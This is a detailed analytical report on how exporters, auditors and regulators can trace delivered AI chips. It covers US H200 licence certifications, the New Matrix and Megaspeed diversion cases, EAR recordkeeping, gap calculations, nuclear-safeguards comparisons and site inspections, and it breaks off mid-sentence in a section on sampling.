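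The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons uses, that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, and that no prohibited party will have remote access. It must also describe to BIS the physical security of the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the goods, and how that company screens its customers. The exporter must list any intended cloud users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

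If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter will find this very hard to check, because somebody can copy the weights without moving any chips.

Before export, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips perform no better than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, cannot be controlled by China or another arms-embargoed country, and may have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample of its choosing. Testing should catch a seller that ships a faster chip labeled as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chips. The laboratory would be well placed to record serial numbers for later checks,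 although the rule does not require this.

| Statement | What the exporter can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications | Design data and test results | Very little |
| US sales and the 50 per cent cap | Its own sales records | Whether customers kept the chips in the United States, and what other exporters sold |
| No harm to US supply | Its order book | What the foundry would otherwise have made |
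| No military or listed users | Names against official lists | The buyer's account of its owners and customers |
| Remote users and customer screening | Whether the documents are complete | Whether they are true and the buyer follows them |
| Use of model weights | The wording of the buyer's promise | Whether the buyer keeps it |
| Physical security | The site, if the buyer allows a visit | Conditions after the visit |

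The exporter can therefore vouch for the chip far better than for the customer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". It expected about 100 more applications a year, few enough to examine individually. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems optimistic for nine certifications with supporting data.

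### From licensed chips to delivered chips

Exporters may deliver far fewer chips than a licence allows. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Buyers also needed permission from Beijing, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that some chips were arriving under Chinese import licences by August. James put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, and said most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

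If ten companies each took 100,000 chips into China, the total would be a million, and the 50 per cent cap would require US customers to have received two million of the same chip. An auditor who counted every licensed chip as delivered would create a large shortage on paper, because many of those chips may never have left the seller. The export record and the buyer's receipt therefore matter more than the licence for tracing the chips.

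### The approved company with an empty office

On November 7, 2026, the *New York Times* reported on New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had cleared earlier that year to build H200s into servers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), whose report appeared in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, found the company's registered address empty. It was a grey shell in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, with wires hanging from the ceiling instead of lights. New Matrix was 17 months old and was not listed in the building's directory, and the reporters found little sign that it existed in China.

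The owner may be a greater concern than the office. Writing about the investigation for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Peng (2026) says Chinese company records connect New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Later reports named the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front for companies connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this.

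In September the *Times* had reported a case similar to New Matrix's, involving another approved company, Maginfra. SETN, a Taiwanese news outlet, reports that the Commerce Department approved dozens of Chinese companies to buy H200s, some with links to blacklisted companies or Chinese military contractors.

None of this shows that New Matrix received or diverted any chips. A new company may register an address before it moves in, or do its work somewhere else. But if the exporter cannot say where the chips will go for assembly, any delivery to New Matrix would be a possible diversion. BIS advises sellers to check a buyer's age, address and online presence, and all three would have raised questions about New Matrix. US officials need the Chinese government's help to inspect a company, but the reporters learned a good deal from the building and its neighbours.

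Even so, the exporter's certifications could all have been true. The January rule requires a description of security at the ultimate consignee. If New Matrix was to assemble servers for other companies, it would have handled the chips before they reached the ultimate consignee, and the rule does not require the same description of an assembler's premises. The exporter also had to confirm that no party to the transaction was on the Entity List, but a connection to a listed fund does not put New Matrix itself on the list. The affiliates rule, which BIS has suspended, might have covered New Matrix if the fund owned at least half of it, but the reported connection does not establish the size of the fund's stake.

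The government's review was supposed to catch what the certifications missed. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Neither account connects this pressure to New Matrix, but if the accounts are accurate, an approval from this period is weaker evidence that anyone examined the buyer closely.

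### Approval of a data centre in advance

Most checks under the validated end-user programme happen before the first shipment. BIS extended the programme to data centres in certain countries in October 2024. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all approve the operator. The operator may have to accept on-site reviews, commit to extensive physical and digital security, and report on its operations. Its government may also have to give assurances. BIS then lists the data centre by name and location in the EAR, and US exporters can ship approved items to it under a general authorisation.

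For the exporter, this replaces a series of licence applications with one check that the site is on the list and the chips are within its terms. The approval covers only the listed data centre, so the exporter can't use it for a different customer or for a second building that isn't listed. An operator that later moves the chips to an unlisted site is outside the authorisation, even if it still owns them all.

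BIS can withdraw the status, and rules it published in December 2024 removed some participants from the programme. In 2025 it also withdrew the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory-chip plants in China, without accusing either company of diversion. A data centre that has passed every inspection can therefore lose its approval if US policy changes. The AI Diffusion Rule reorganised the data-centre version of the programme in January 2025, and BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. A seller should check the current regulations before relying on an older approval.

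### Five countries and the exclusion for US companies

The November 2026 licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers of advanced chips within those countries. Most companies there had not needed a licence before. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The requirement does not apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met", according to BIS's summary of the rule. Morrison Foerster says that this company is the ultimate consignee or end user, and that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report. If an American cloud company orders servers for its own data centre in Johor and a Taiwanese manufacturer ships them there,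 the manufacturer must report.

BIS's summary does not list what the report must contain, so an exporter must consult the regulation for the required details and deadlines. To help anyone trace the chips later, a report would need at least their model, quantity, serial numbers and installation address, and the name of the US parent. A report with only the buyer's name and the sale value would show that a shipment took place but would be of little use to an inspector checking installed chips.

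A US headquarters alone might be enough for the exclusion, because BIS's summary accepts either that or a US parent. A company based in Texas and owned by a Singaporean group would seem to qualify. A company based in San Jose with a parent in Shenzhen might also qualify, but it would still need a licence under the separate rule for companies with Chinese parents. An exporter therefore has to trace the owners even when the buyer is American. The exclusion also does not replace the new licence for remote access.

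Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period. An auditor who finds a delivery to Singapore in early December 2026 without a licence should check when it left before treating it as a violation.

BIS is also threatening countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations for foreign companies involved in the evasion. An honest Malaysian data centre could lose access to chips because other companies smuggled them, much as a company can end up on the Unverified List because its government blocks inspections.

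### What happens when a transfer cannot be verified

When an exporter's chips cannot be found, some consequences follow automatically from the terms of its permission, but the more severe ones mostly require a decision by BIS. No general rule cancels the exporter's permissions in that situation.

| Permission | Automatic consequences | What BIS may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for H200-class chips | None simply because a past transfer is unverified. A new application without the certifications faces a presumption of denial. | Add conditions, suspend or revoke the licence, or refuse the next one |
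| Validated end-user status | The authorisation does not cover an unlisted site or a use outside its terms. | Narrow or withdraw the status |
| Exclusion for US companies in the five countries | If the buyer does not qualify or the reporting requirements are not met, the sale needs a licence. | Penalise an unlicensed sale |
| Licence exceptions | Exporters cannot use them for a sale involving a party on the Unverified List. | Add a party to that list, or suspend an exception |

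BIS can revoke a testing laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then automatically loses case-by-case review until it notifies BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. An exporter can therefore face a delay through no fault of its own, so it would be wise to have a second laboratory in mind.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Hangzhou in four equal shipments. After the second shipment, an auditor visits the data centre and finds 3,800 of the 5,000 chips. The operator says the other 1,200 are in another building, but will not say where.

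The licence is still valid, but the exporter should hold the third shipment, because the missing chips are an unresolved red flag.

The exporter should also write to BIS. Under section 764.2(g) of the EAR, an exporter's statements to BIS remain in effect, and the exporter must correct them as soon as it learns something that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that an important fact has changed or may change. A licence normally lasts four years, so this duty matters long after the application. Here the exporter described the security of one building and has now heard that some of the chips are in another, so it should tell BIS without waiting for proof that something is wrong.

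BIS could then accept an explanation, require an inspection before the next delivery, or suspend the licence. Section 750.8 allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and to have a shipment already on its way returned or unloaded. An applicant for a new licence has more protection, because BIS must give notice that it intends to refuse and allow the applicant 20 days to respond.

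The exporter's liability depends on where the chips are and what it told BIS:

- If the chips are in another building that the cloud company owns, the company may have broken a licence condition about location, or it may just have kept poor records.
- If the cloud company sold them to another Chinese company, it made an in-country transfer without a licence. The exporter's position would depend on what it knew.
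- If the exporter told BIS that it had inspected the second building when it had not, it made a false statement, even if all 1,200 chips are there.

The EAR's ban on false statements to BIS does not mention intent, so an exporter that repeats a buyer's lie in good faith could in principle face a civil penalty. Criminal liability requires more, such as a wilful violation or a knowingly false statement to a federal agency. A careful exporter therefore identifies which facts came from the buyer and keeps a record of how it checked them. Writing "The customer states that it has no military users" is safer than stating it as fact, although the rule may still require the exporter to confirm it.

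The most severe consequence is a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of anything subject to the EAR and restricts other companies from supplying it with such goods. BIS can impose one as a penalty for violations, or for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. It can also issue a renewable 180-day temporary order to prevent an imminent violation. Missing chips alone would not be grounds for a denial order. For a company like Nvidia, an order would stop far more than its trade in AI chips, which may make BIS reluctant to use one against a large supplier.

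The buyer can also lose its access. BIS has put companies on the Entity List for evasive or misleading behaviour during end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The cloud company in Hangzhou may therefore be worse off if it lies about the second building than if it admits that its records are a mess.

Chips that have already arrived may keep running in the meantime. But Hogan Lovells notes the May 2026 guidance that left existing chips in use applies only "until further notice from BIS".

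### Tying permission to the share of sales verified

The January 2026 rule does not require exporters to have verified any minimum share of their past sales. A regulator could add such a test, for example by giving faster licences to exporters that can locate 95 per cent of the chips they have sold. Sellers that have always relied on paperwork would then have a financial reason to visit their customers. But the test would need careful design, because an exporter's percentage can rise while the number of missing chips stays the same.

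Suppose an exporter has sold 100,000 chips and located 93,000. It could reach 95 per cent by finding 2,000 of the missing 7,000, which might take months of work with uncooperative resellers. Or it could sell another 40,000 chips to large American cloud companies that readily confirm delivery. It would then have located 133,000 of 140,000, or 95 per cent, but the same 7,000 chips would still be missing. The exporter might also stop selling to small or new customers, because checking them costs more per chip.

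How unchecked sales are counted matters just as much. If they are excluded from the verification rate, the exporter can inspect the 50,000 chips that are easiest to find, locate 49,500 of them and report a rate of 99 per cent. If they count as unverified, the exporter has a reason to check every sale, but also to accept weak evidence such as a photograph or a signed letter. An independent inspector who chose the sales at random would make both tactics harder.

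A fixed threshold can also discourage exporters from checking for losses and reporting them. An exporter that had located 95,100 of its 100,000 chips would keep its certificate. If it then discovered that 200 of those had disappeared and reported the loss, the located share would fall to 94.9 per cent and it would lose the certificate. The regulator could reduce this problem by lowering an exporter's privileges in small steps, and by not counting a loss against an exporter that reports it promptly and stops supplying the buyer.

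Percentages also favour large sellers. At 95 per cent, a company that has sold 1,000 chips may lose track of 50, while a company that has sold a million may lose track of 50,000, enough for a very large data centre. A limit on the number of missing chips would address that, but a large seller would find it hard to meet even with excellent checks. A regulator could use both, judging the exporter's checks by the percentage and using the number of missing chips to decide which buyers to investigate first.

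## Matching sales records against the chips that can be found

To calculate what share of its chips have been located, an exporter needs a list of the chips it sold and a list of the chips that have since been found. Serial numbers are the best way to match the lists, and a recent discovery in Shanghai shows how much an investigator can learn from them.

Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, as security for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) bank loan. The rack's serial number was in loan documents that reached Chinese regulators in November 2026. Bloomberg looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, 2026). Gigabyte declined to name its buyer. It then opened an inquiry (Deccan Chronicle,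 *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026) and traced the rack to a customer in Malaysia (Radar Digital, *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia*, 2026).

How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai is still unclear. The loan papers also rely on what the borrower reports, and a dishonest borrower might pledge equipment it does not have. Even so, one number in a bank's paperwork made it possible to identify the manufacturer and its customer within days.

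### Who keeps which records

No single company has the full history of a chip. The server maker can match a chip's serial number to a server's, but everyone further along the chain deals only with the server, which makes individual chips much harder to trace, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* notes.

| Record | Who holds it | Where the trail can break |
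|---|---|---|
| Orders and contracts | Seller and buyer | The buyer may be a front for someone else |
| Chip serial numbers | Nvidia and the server maker | Papers for a server rarely list the chips inside |
| Server and rack serial numbers | Server maker, first buyer | An owner can move the chips to another server |
| Invoices | Seller, buyer, tax authorities | They may give only a server model and a price |
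| US export filings | Exporter, US government | A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia has none |
| Shipping papers and customs declarations | Forwarder, carrier, customs offices | The description may be vague or false |
| Onward sales | Distributor | The original seller may have no right to see them |
| Installation logs | Owner, data centre operator | A landlord may record racks and power, but not chips |
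| Warranty and service logs | Server maker, Nvidia, repairer | A repair can replace one serial number with another |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, invoices from China's tax administration show that Sharetronic, a Chinese company, sold about 300 Super Micro and Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. The model numbers showed that any chip available in those servers would have come under US controls. The invoices did not identify the chips or the supplier, so an auditor could not match the servers to any exporter's sales.

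Part 762 of the EAR sets a five-year retention period for nearly all the records it covers, including contracts, correspondence, invoices and export filings. It exempts certain minor documents, such as warranty and inspection certificates, although warranty data identified the maker of the Shanghai rack.

The five years run from the latest of the export, any later reexport or diversion that the record-keeper knows about, and the end of the transaction. Suppose a server maker shipped an order in December 2022 and learned in March 2025 that the buyer had resold it to a company in Jakarta. It must keep the records until March 2030. If it had never asked and never learned of the resale, it could discard them in December 2027. Sellers can begin discarding records of the earliest controlled sales in late 2027, unless BIS or another agency has requested them, in which case sellers need written permission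 to destroy them.

The recordkeeping duty in Part 762 of the EAR applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part in an export, including freight forwarders, and to anyone else whom a specific provision of the EAR requires to keep records. A small foreign reseller may not be covered or may not know about the duty. Part 762 does not generally require a seller to create a list of serial numbers, so a company that kept every invoice for five years may still be unable to identify which chips it sold.

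### Calculating the gap

The calculation itself is simple subtraction:

Unaccounted-for chips = chips shipped − chips found in place − documented resales − returns − scrapped chips − chips in transit

Every number has to refer to the same buyer and the same date. The auditor should also do the calculation separately for each chip model, because a surplus of old chips can otherwise hide a shortage of new ones.

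In an invented example, a cloud company in Jakarta has received 10,000 chips, and an auditor finds 8,200 of them. The company has papers for 900 resold to a firm in Bangkok, 150 returned as defective, 50 scrapped and 300 in transit to a second site. That leaves 400 unaccounted for. If the 10,000 includes the seller's replacements for the 150 defective chips, the auditor has to subtract the returns, or the company will appear to have lost 150 chips that went back to the factory.

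The result is easier to interpret if the auditor also sorts all 10,000 chips by the quality of the evidence:

| Class | Evidence | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An independent person has matched the chip to its location | 8,200 |
| Documented but unchecked | Papers explain where the chip went, but nobody independent has looked | 1,400 |
| Unverifiable | No reliable record or inspection establishes where it is | 400 |
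| Shown to be diverted | Good evidence places it somewhere its export did not permit | 0 |

Suppose police later find 40 of the chips in Shenzhen without a licence, and their serial numbers match the batch supposedly sent to Bangkok. Those 40 are now classed as diverted, but the original balance still shows 400 chips unaccounted for, because the false contract had already counted the 40 as accounted for. The auditor should stop trusting the contract and move the other 860 chips in the batch to the unverifiable class, bringing its total to 1,260. A company can therefore reduce its gap to zero with forged paperwork, and an auditor who reports only the gap will miss the diversion.

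Totals can also match when some of the chips are the wrong ones. A company that had sold 400 chips illegally could borrow 400 from a neighbour before the auditor's visit. The auditor would find nothing wrong by counting the chips, but comparing serial numbers would reveal 400 missing chips and 400 that belonged to someone else.

### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now on the Entity List, is the largest public case of this kind. It began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes how 7Road sold it to a company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Megaspeed had $5.7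 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and it did not explain where the money came from.

Bloomberg found the imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes its two central figures: Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to some 86,000. The difference is

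136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips,

or about 37 per cent of the imports. This sum includes only the first two terms of the balance, since the published figures give no numbers for resales, returns, scrapped chips or chips in transit. Documents for any of those would shrink the gap. The gap could also be larger, because 136,000 is a minimum. Epoch AI uses the 50,000 in its estimate of smuggling to China, but allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

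It is unclear what the 50,000 refers to. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. If the shortfall is in the sales count, the records to check first are those of server makers such as Aivres, reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers. If Nvidia had a complete sales count but could not find the chips at the sites, Megaspeed and its landlords are the ones to ask.

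Thairath Online reports that more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, which would be over 68,000. Yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the data centres, according to MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a reposted summary of the same investigation. If "a few thousand" means 5,000 and applies to the whole catalogue, the other 81,000 chips in it were older models, although Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000 of those. More than 63,000 Blackwells would then be missing from the catalogue, partly offset in the total count by a surplus of at least 13,000 older chips.

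At least one of these numbers must be incomplete or wrong. The customs data may omit some older chips, the catalogue may include hardware from another source, or the summary may misstate the original. A list by model and serial number would quickly resolve the discrepancy.

### What Nvidia and Megaspeed say

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its site visits had located all the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed. It also said US officials had confirmed, when asked, that it could keep supplying the company. In December, Nvidia said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. MEXC reported that Nvidia then said it had identified "substantially" all of the products, a weaker claim than its November one. Nvidia also said it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

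Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but Stanciuc reports that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The operators may have known the tenant by another name, since Megaspeed works in Malaysia through an affiliate called Speedmatrix. If they did not, Nvidia's list of sites was wrong, and part of the 86,000 is also in doubt.

Nvidia says it has banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed since June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department has allowed. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is enough to fill more than 240 racks, which is hard to explain as spare parts. The ban may not have reached every server maker and reseller that had Nvidia chips in stock, a common weakness when a chip designer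 sells through partners.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and review its compliance, as its Singaporean director, Tan, announced (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The company promised a "comprehensive census" (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*). Because Megaspeed is the law firm's client, outsiders would need the chips' serial numbers and locations, and the date of the count, to check it.

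On the public evidence, the 86,000 catalogued chips are documented but unchecked. Nvidia has seen hardware at the sites, but it sold the chips and has an interest in the result. The 50,000 are unverifiable, although many might be reclassified if Nvidia published a list of what it found in the warehouses. Nobody has shown that any particular chip in the gap was diverted.

The Shanghai rack does not change this yet. It was at a data centre linked to Alice Huang, but Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and the published accounts do not identify Gigabyte's Malaysian customer as Megaspeed. Even if the rack came from Megaspeed, it would account for only 72 of the 50,000 chips.

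### The official inquiries

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. BIS inspected one of the company's Malaysian data centres late that year, and the visit raised further suspicion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion*. The Department of Justice (2026) described what followed in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17. In May 2025, investigators requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS conducted an end-use check with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement did not include the results of the check or a count of missing chips.

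The first request for records came earlier than this timeline suggests. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that US authorities had asked for records on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He also described a post-shipment review of whether the hardware had reached the customer and destination named in the sales papers. In a transcript released on December 7, Teter said that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership had raised concerns when Nvidia first reviewed Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

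At least one other supplier apparently had doubts sooner. According to the newsletter Second Order by TKN (*Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*, 2026), a Justice Department release of December 8 says that an unnamed American server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. MEXC dates most of Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases to the six weeks before May 15, 2025. If both accounts are right, other suppliers sold Megaspeed most of its chips after that hold began.

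Malaysia and Singapore have their own inquiries. Malaysia's police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), though the minister would not say whether they had found evidence. The trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix's chips left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Customs should have both the import declarations and any export declarations, so comparing them is the most likely way to explain the gap. The ministry denied that it had cleared Megaspeed and described its earlier visits to the data centres as routine, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026).

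Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The import records, Nvidia's count and Megaspeed's files were therefore in at least three countries whose investigators were not fully sharing them. As of December 7, 2026, nobody had charged Megaspeed.

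On November 18, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House energy committee, requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*). The next day, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking for answers and documents by December 1 about whether the department had let Nvidia interfere with the investigation.

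AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Nvidia contacted the Commerce investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had allowed it to get in touch. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". The Democrats' request is mainly about influence, but the files they requested probably also contain the count that Nvidia gave to officials and the findings of the June 2025 check. An auditor could use both to replace Bloomberg's customs estimate with a much more reliable one.

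### Innocent explanations

Megaspeed may have diverted none of the 50,000 chips. Each of the ordinary explanations would have left a record:

| Possible explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in storage, waiting for space or power | Warehouse receipts and insurance schedules with serial numbers |
| They arrived after Nvidia's count | Import dates, compared with the dates of Nvidia's visits |
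| The customs data include some chips twice, in Malaysia and then in Indonesia | Malaysian export declarations, matched to Indonesian import declarations |
| Megaspeed sold some to another company in the region | The contract, proof of payment and the buyer's installation log |
| Defective chips went back to the manufacturer | Return authorisations and repair logs |
| Some were at sites that Nvidia did not visit | Leases, access logs and electricity bills |
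| Someone confused chips with servers or pieces of silicon | Packing lists and the server maker's parts lists |

Nvidia has offered storage as the explanation, and the timing of the purchases supports it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for sales to Malaysia from May 15, 2025, so a company might well have bought all the chips it could before then and looked for somewhere to run them later. Fifty thousand chips would fit in about 700 racks of 72, which a few large warehouses could hold. Running them would take more than 80 megawatts, at about 120 kilowatts per rack, and few data centres have that much spare power.

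But storage becomes a less convincing explanation as the months pass. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, the 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion, and they lose value every time Nvidia releases a faster model. A company that stores them for half a year earns nothing from them in that time, while its lenders presumably expect payment.

The date of Nvidia's count could also explain a good part of the gap. The 17,544 chips that arrived in November 2025 are probably among the 136,000. If Nvidia took its inventory before they arrived, they account for about a third of the gap, leaving 32,456 chips unexplained. Double counting between Malaysia and Indonesia might explain as much of the gap, because Megaspeed had operations in both countries.

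Returns are unlikely to explain much, since even if 5 per cent of all the chips had failed and been returned, that would be only 6,800. A mistake about units could be much bigger, because each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and counting those instead of chips would double the total. The November shipment does not look like such a mistake, since it works out at about $44,900 per chip, a believable price for a complete GB300.

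A lawful resale would be easy to document if it took place. Until November 2026, Megaspeed generally needed no licence to sell chips to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. Such a buyer would have little reason to hide, and its installation log could quickly account for thousands of chips now classed as unverifiable.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have kept this kind of account for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries have diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian use, and its basic calculation is close to the one for chips:

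Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or a liquid, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero. Scales and chemical tests have small errors, and some material sticks to the equipment. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is about 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Inspectors therefore ask whether a difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

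Fuel rods are different because inspectors can count them. If a plant receives 500 rods and ships 200, it should have exactly 300, and inaccurate scales can't explain a missing one. In 2000 the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut realised it could not find two used rods that its records had last listed in the storage pool about twenty years earlier. A long investigation concluded that they had most likely gone to a waste site by mistake.

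Chips, like the rods, do not evaporate or stick to pipes, so a gap between sales and inventory means that a record is missing, a chip is missing or somebody has miscounted. All three are possible at Megaspeed. A record and a chip can both go missing without any theft, as the Millstone case illustrates, but the owner still has to find out what happened.

The comparison works less well for the published Megaspeed figures, because neither is a true count of items. Reporters compiled one from customs declarations as a minimum, and the other is a number of servers and racks converted into chips. Until someone compares serial numbers, an analyst has to allow for errors in both figures, as an inspector does when measuring plutonium powder.

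There was also no complete list of AI chips when the controls began in 2022, whereas the IAEA starts by verifying what nuclear material a country says it has and then tracks changes. The chips have since spread among many more owners than plutonium ever had, and most of those owners may resell them without telling anyone. There is also no agreed number of missing chips that should cause alarm, while for plutonium the threshold is 8 kilograms.

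The biggest difference from nuclear safeguards is access. Countries agree by treaty to declare their nuclear material and admit IAEA inspectors, but a company that buys chips usually makes no such promise unless a licence or special approval requires it.

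## Inspecting delivered chips and confirming where they are

Most buyers of AI chips have never promised to admit inspectors, so anyone who wants to see the chips has to rely on a contract, a licence condition or the host's goodwill. Requests usually come from US officials, the server maker, the chip designer, or auditors hired by one of the companies involved.

### Who carries out the inspections

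BIS inspects delivered chips through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer, asks to see the chips and compares them with the export papers. BIS can punish a company that misleads it, but its officers cannot enter a building in Johor without the Malaysian government's consent.

BIS also has few people for the job. In 2024 it had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Embassy staff and agents on short trips from the United States also carry out checks, and all three groups together made about 1,500 in 2023. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If one in ten concerned AI servers, BIS would have made about 150 such visits worldwide that year. Congress raised the bureau's budget for 2026, so the current numbers may be higher.

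The server maker is better informed because it knows which serial numbers it shipped, and it can make site visits a condition of sale or warranty service. But it hopes to win the customer's next order, which gives it a reason not to inspect too closely. Nvidia has the same conflict of interest, but unlike the others, it can check the identity it builds into its newer chips. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would continue its "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

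A hired auditor has no sale at stake, but whoever pays can influence what the auditor sees. If the buyer hires the auditor, as Megaspeed hired its law firm, the buyer can choose which buildings the auditor enters. An auditor picked by BIS and paid by the exporter would be harder to influence.

### What an inspector has to confirm

Finding the right number of boxes settles very little. The inspector has several questions to answer, and for each of them there is an easy kind of evidence and a better one:

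| Question | Easy evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the servers here? | A count of the cases | A sample that the inspector picks from the seller's list |
| Are they the ones the seller exported? | The label on each case | An identity code from the chip itself, matched to the manufacturer's records |
| Do they work, with all their chips inside? | Closed cases and lights | A short computing job that runs at the expected speed |
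| Who owns them? | The host's word | The contract and proof of payment |
| Who uses them? | The operator's list of customers | Account, payment and network records |
| Will they stay? | A signed promise | Further visits without notice, or remote checks |

An eight-chip server with its chips removed looks the same from the front as a complete one, so the inspector has to switch it on or open it. Electricity use provides another check. A hall of 200 H100 servers draws up to about 2 megawatts under full load, so a landlord who bills the tenant for a tenth of that has good reason to question what the hall contains. Stored servers draw no power, however, so meter readings can't be used to check whether crates contain servers.

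### How many servers to check

A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers. At ten minutes each, one inspector would need about five weeks to examine them all, so in practice inspectors take a sample. If a share *p* of the servers is missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then

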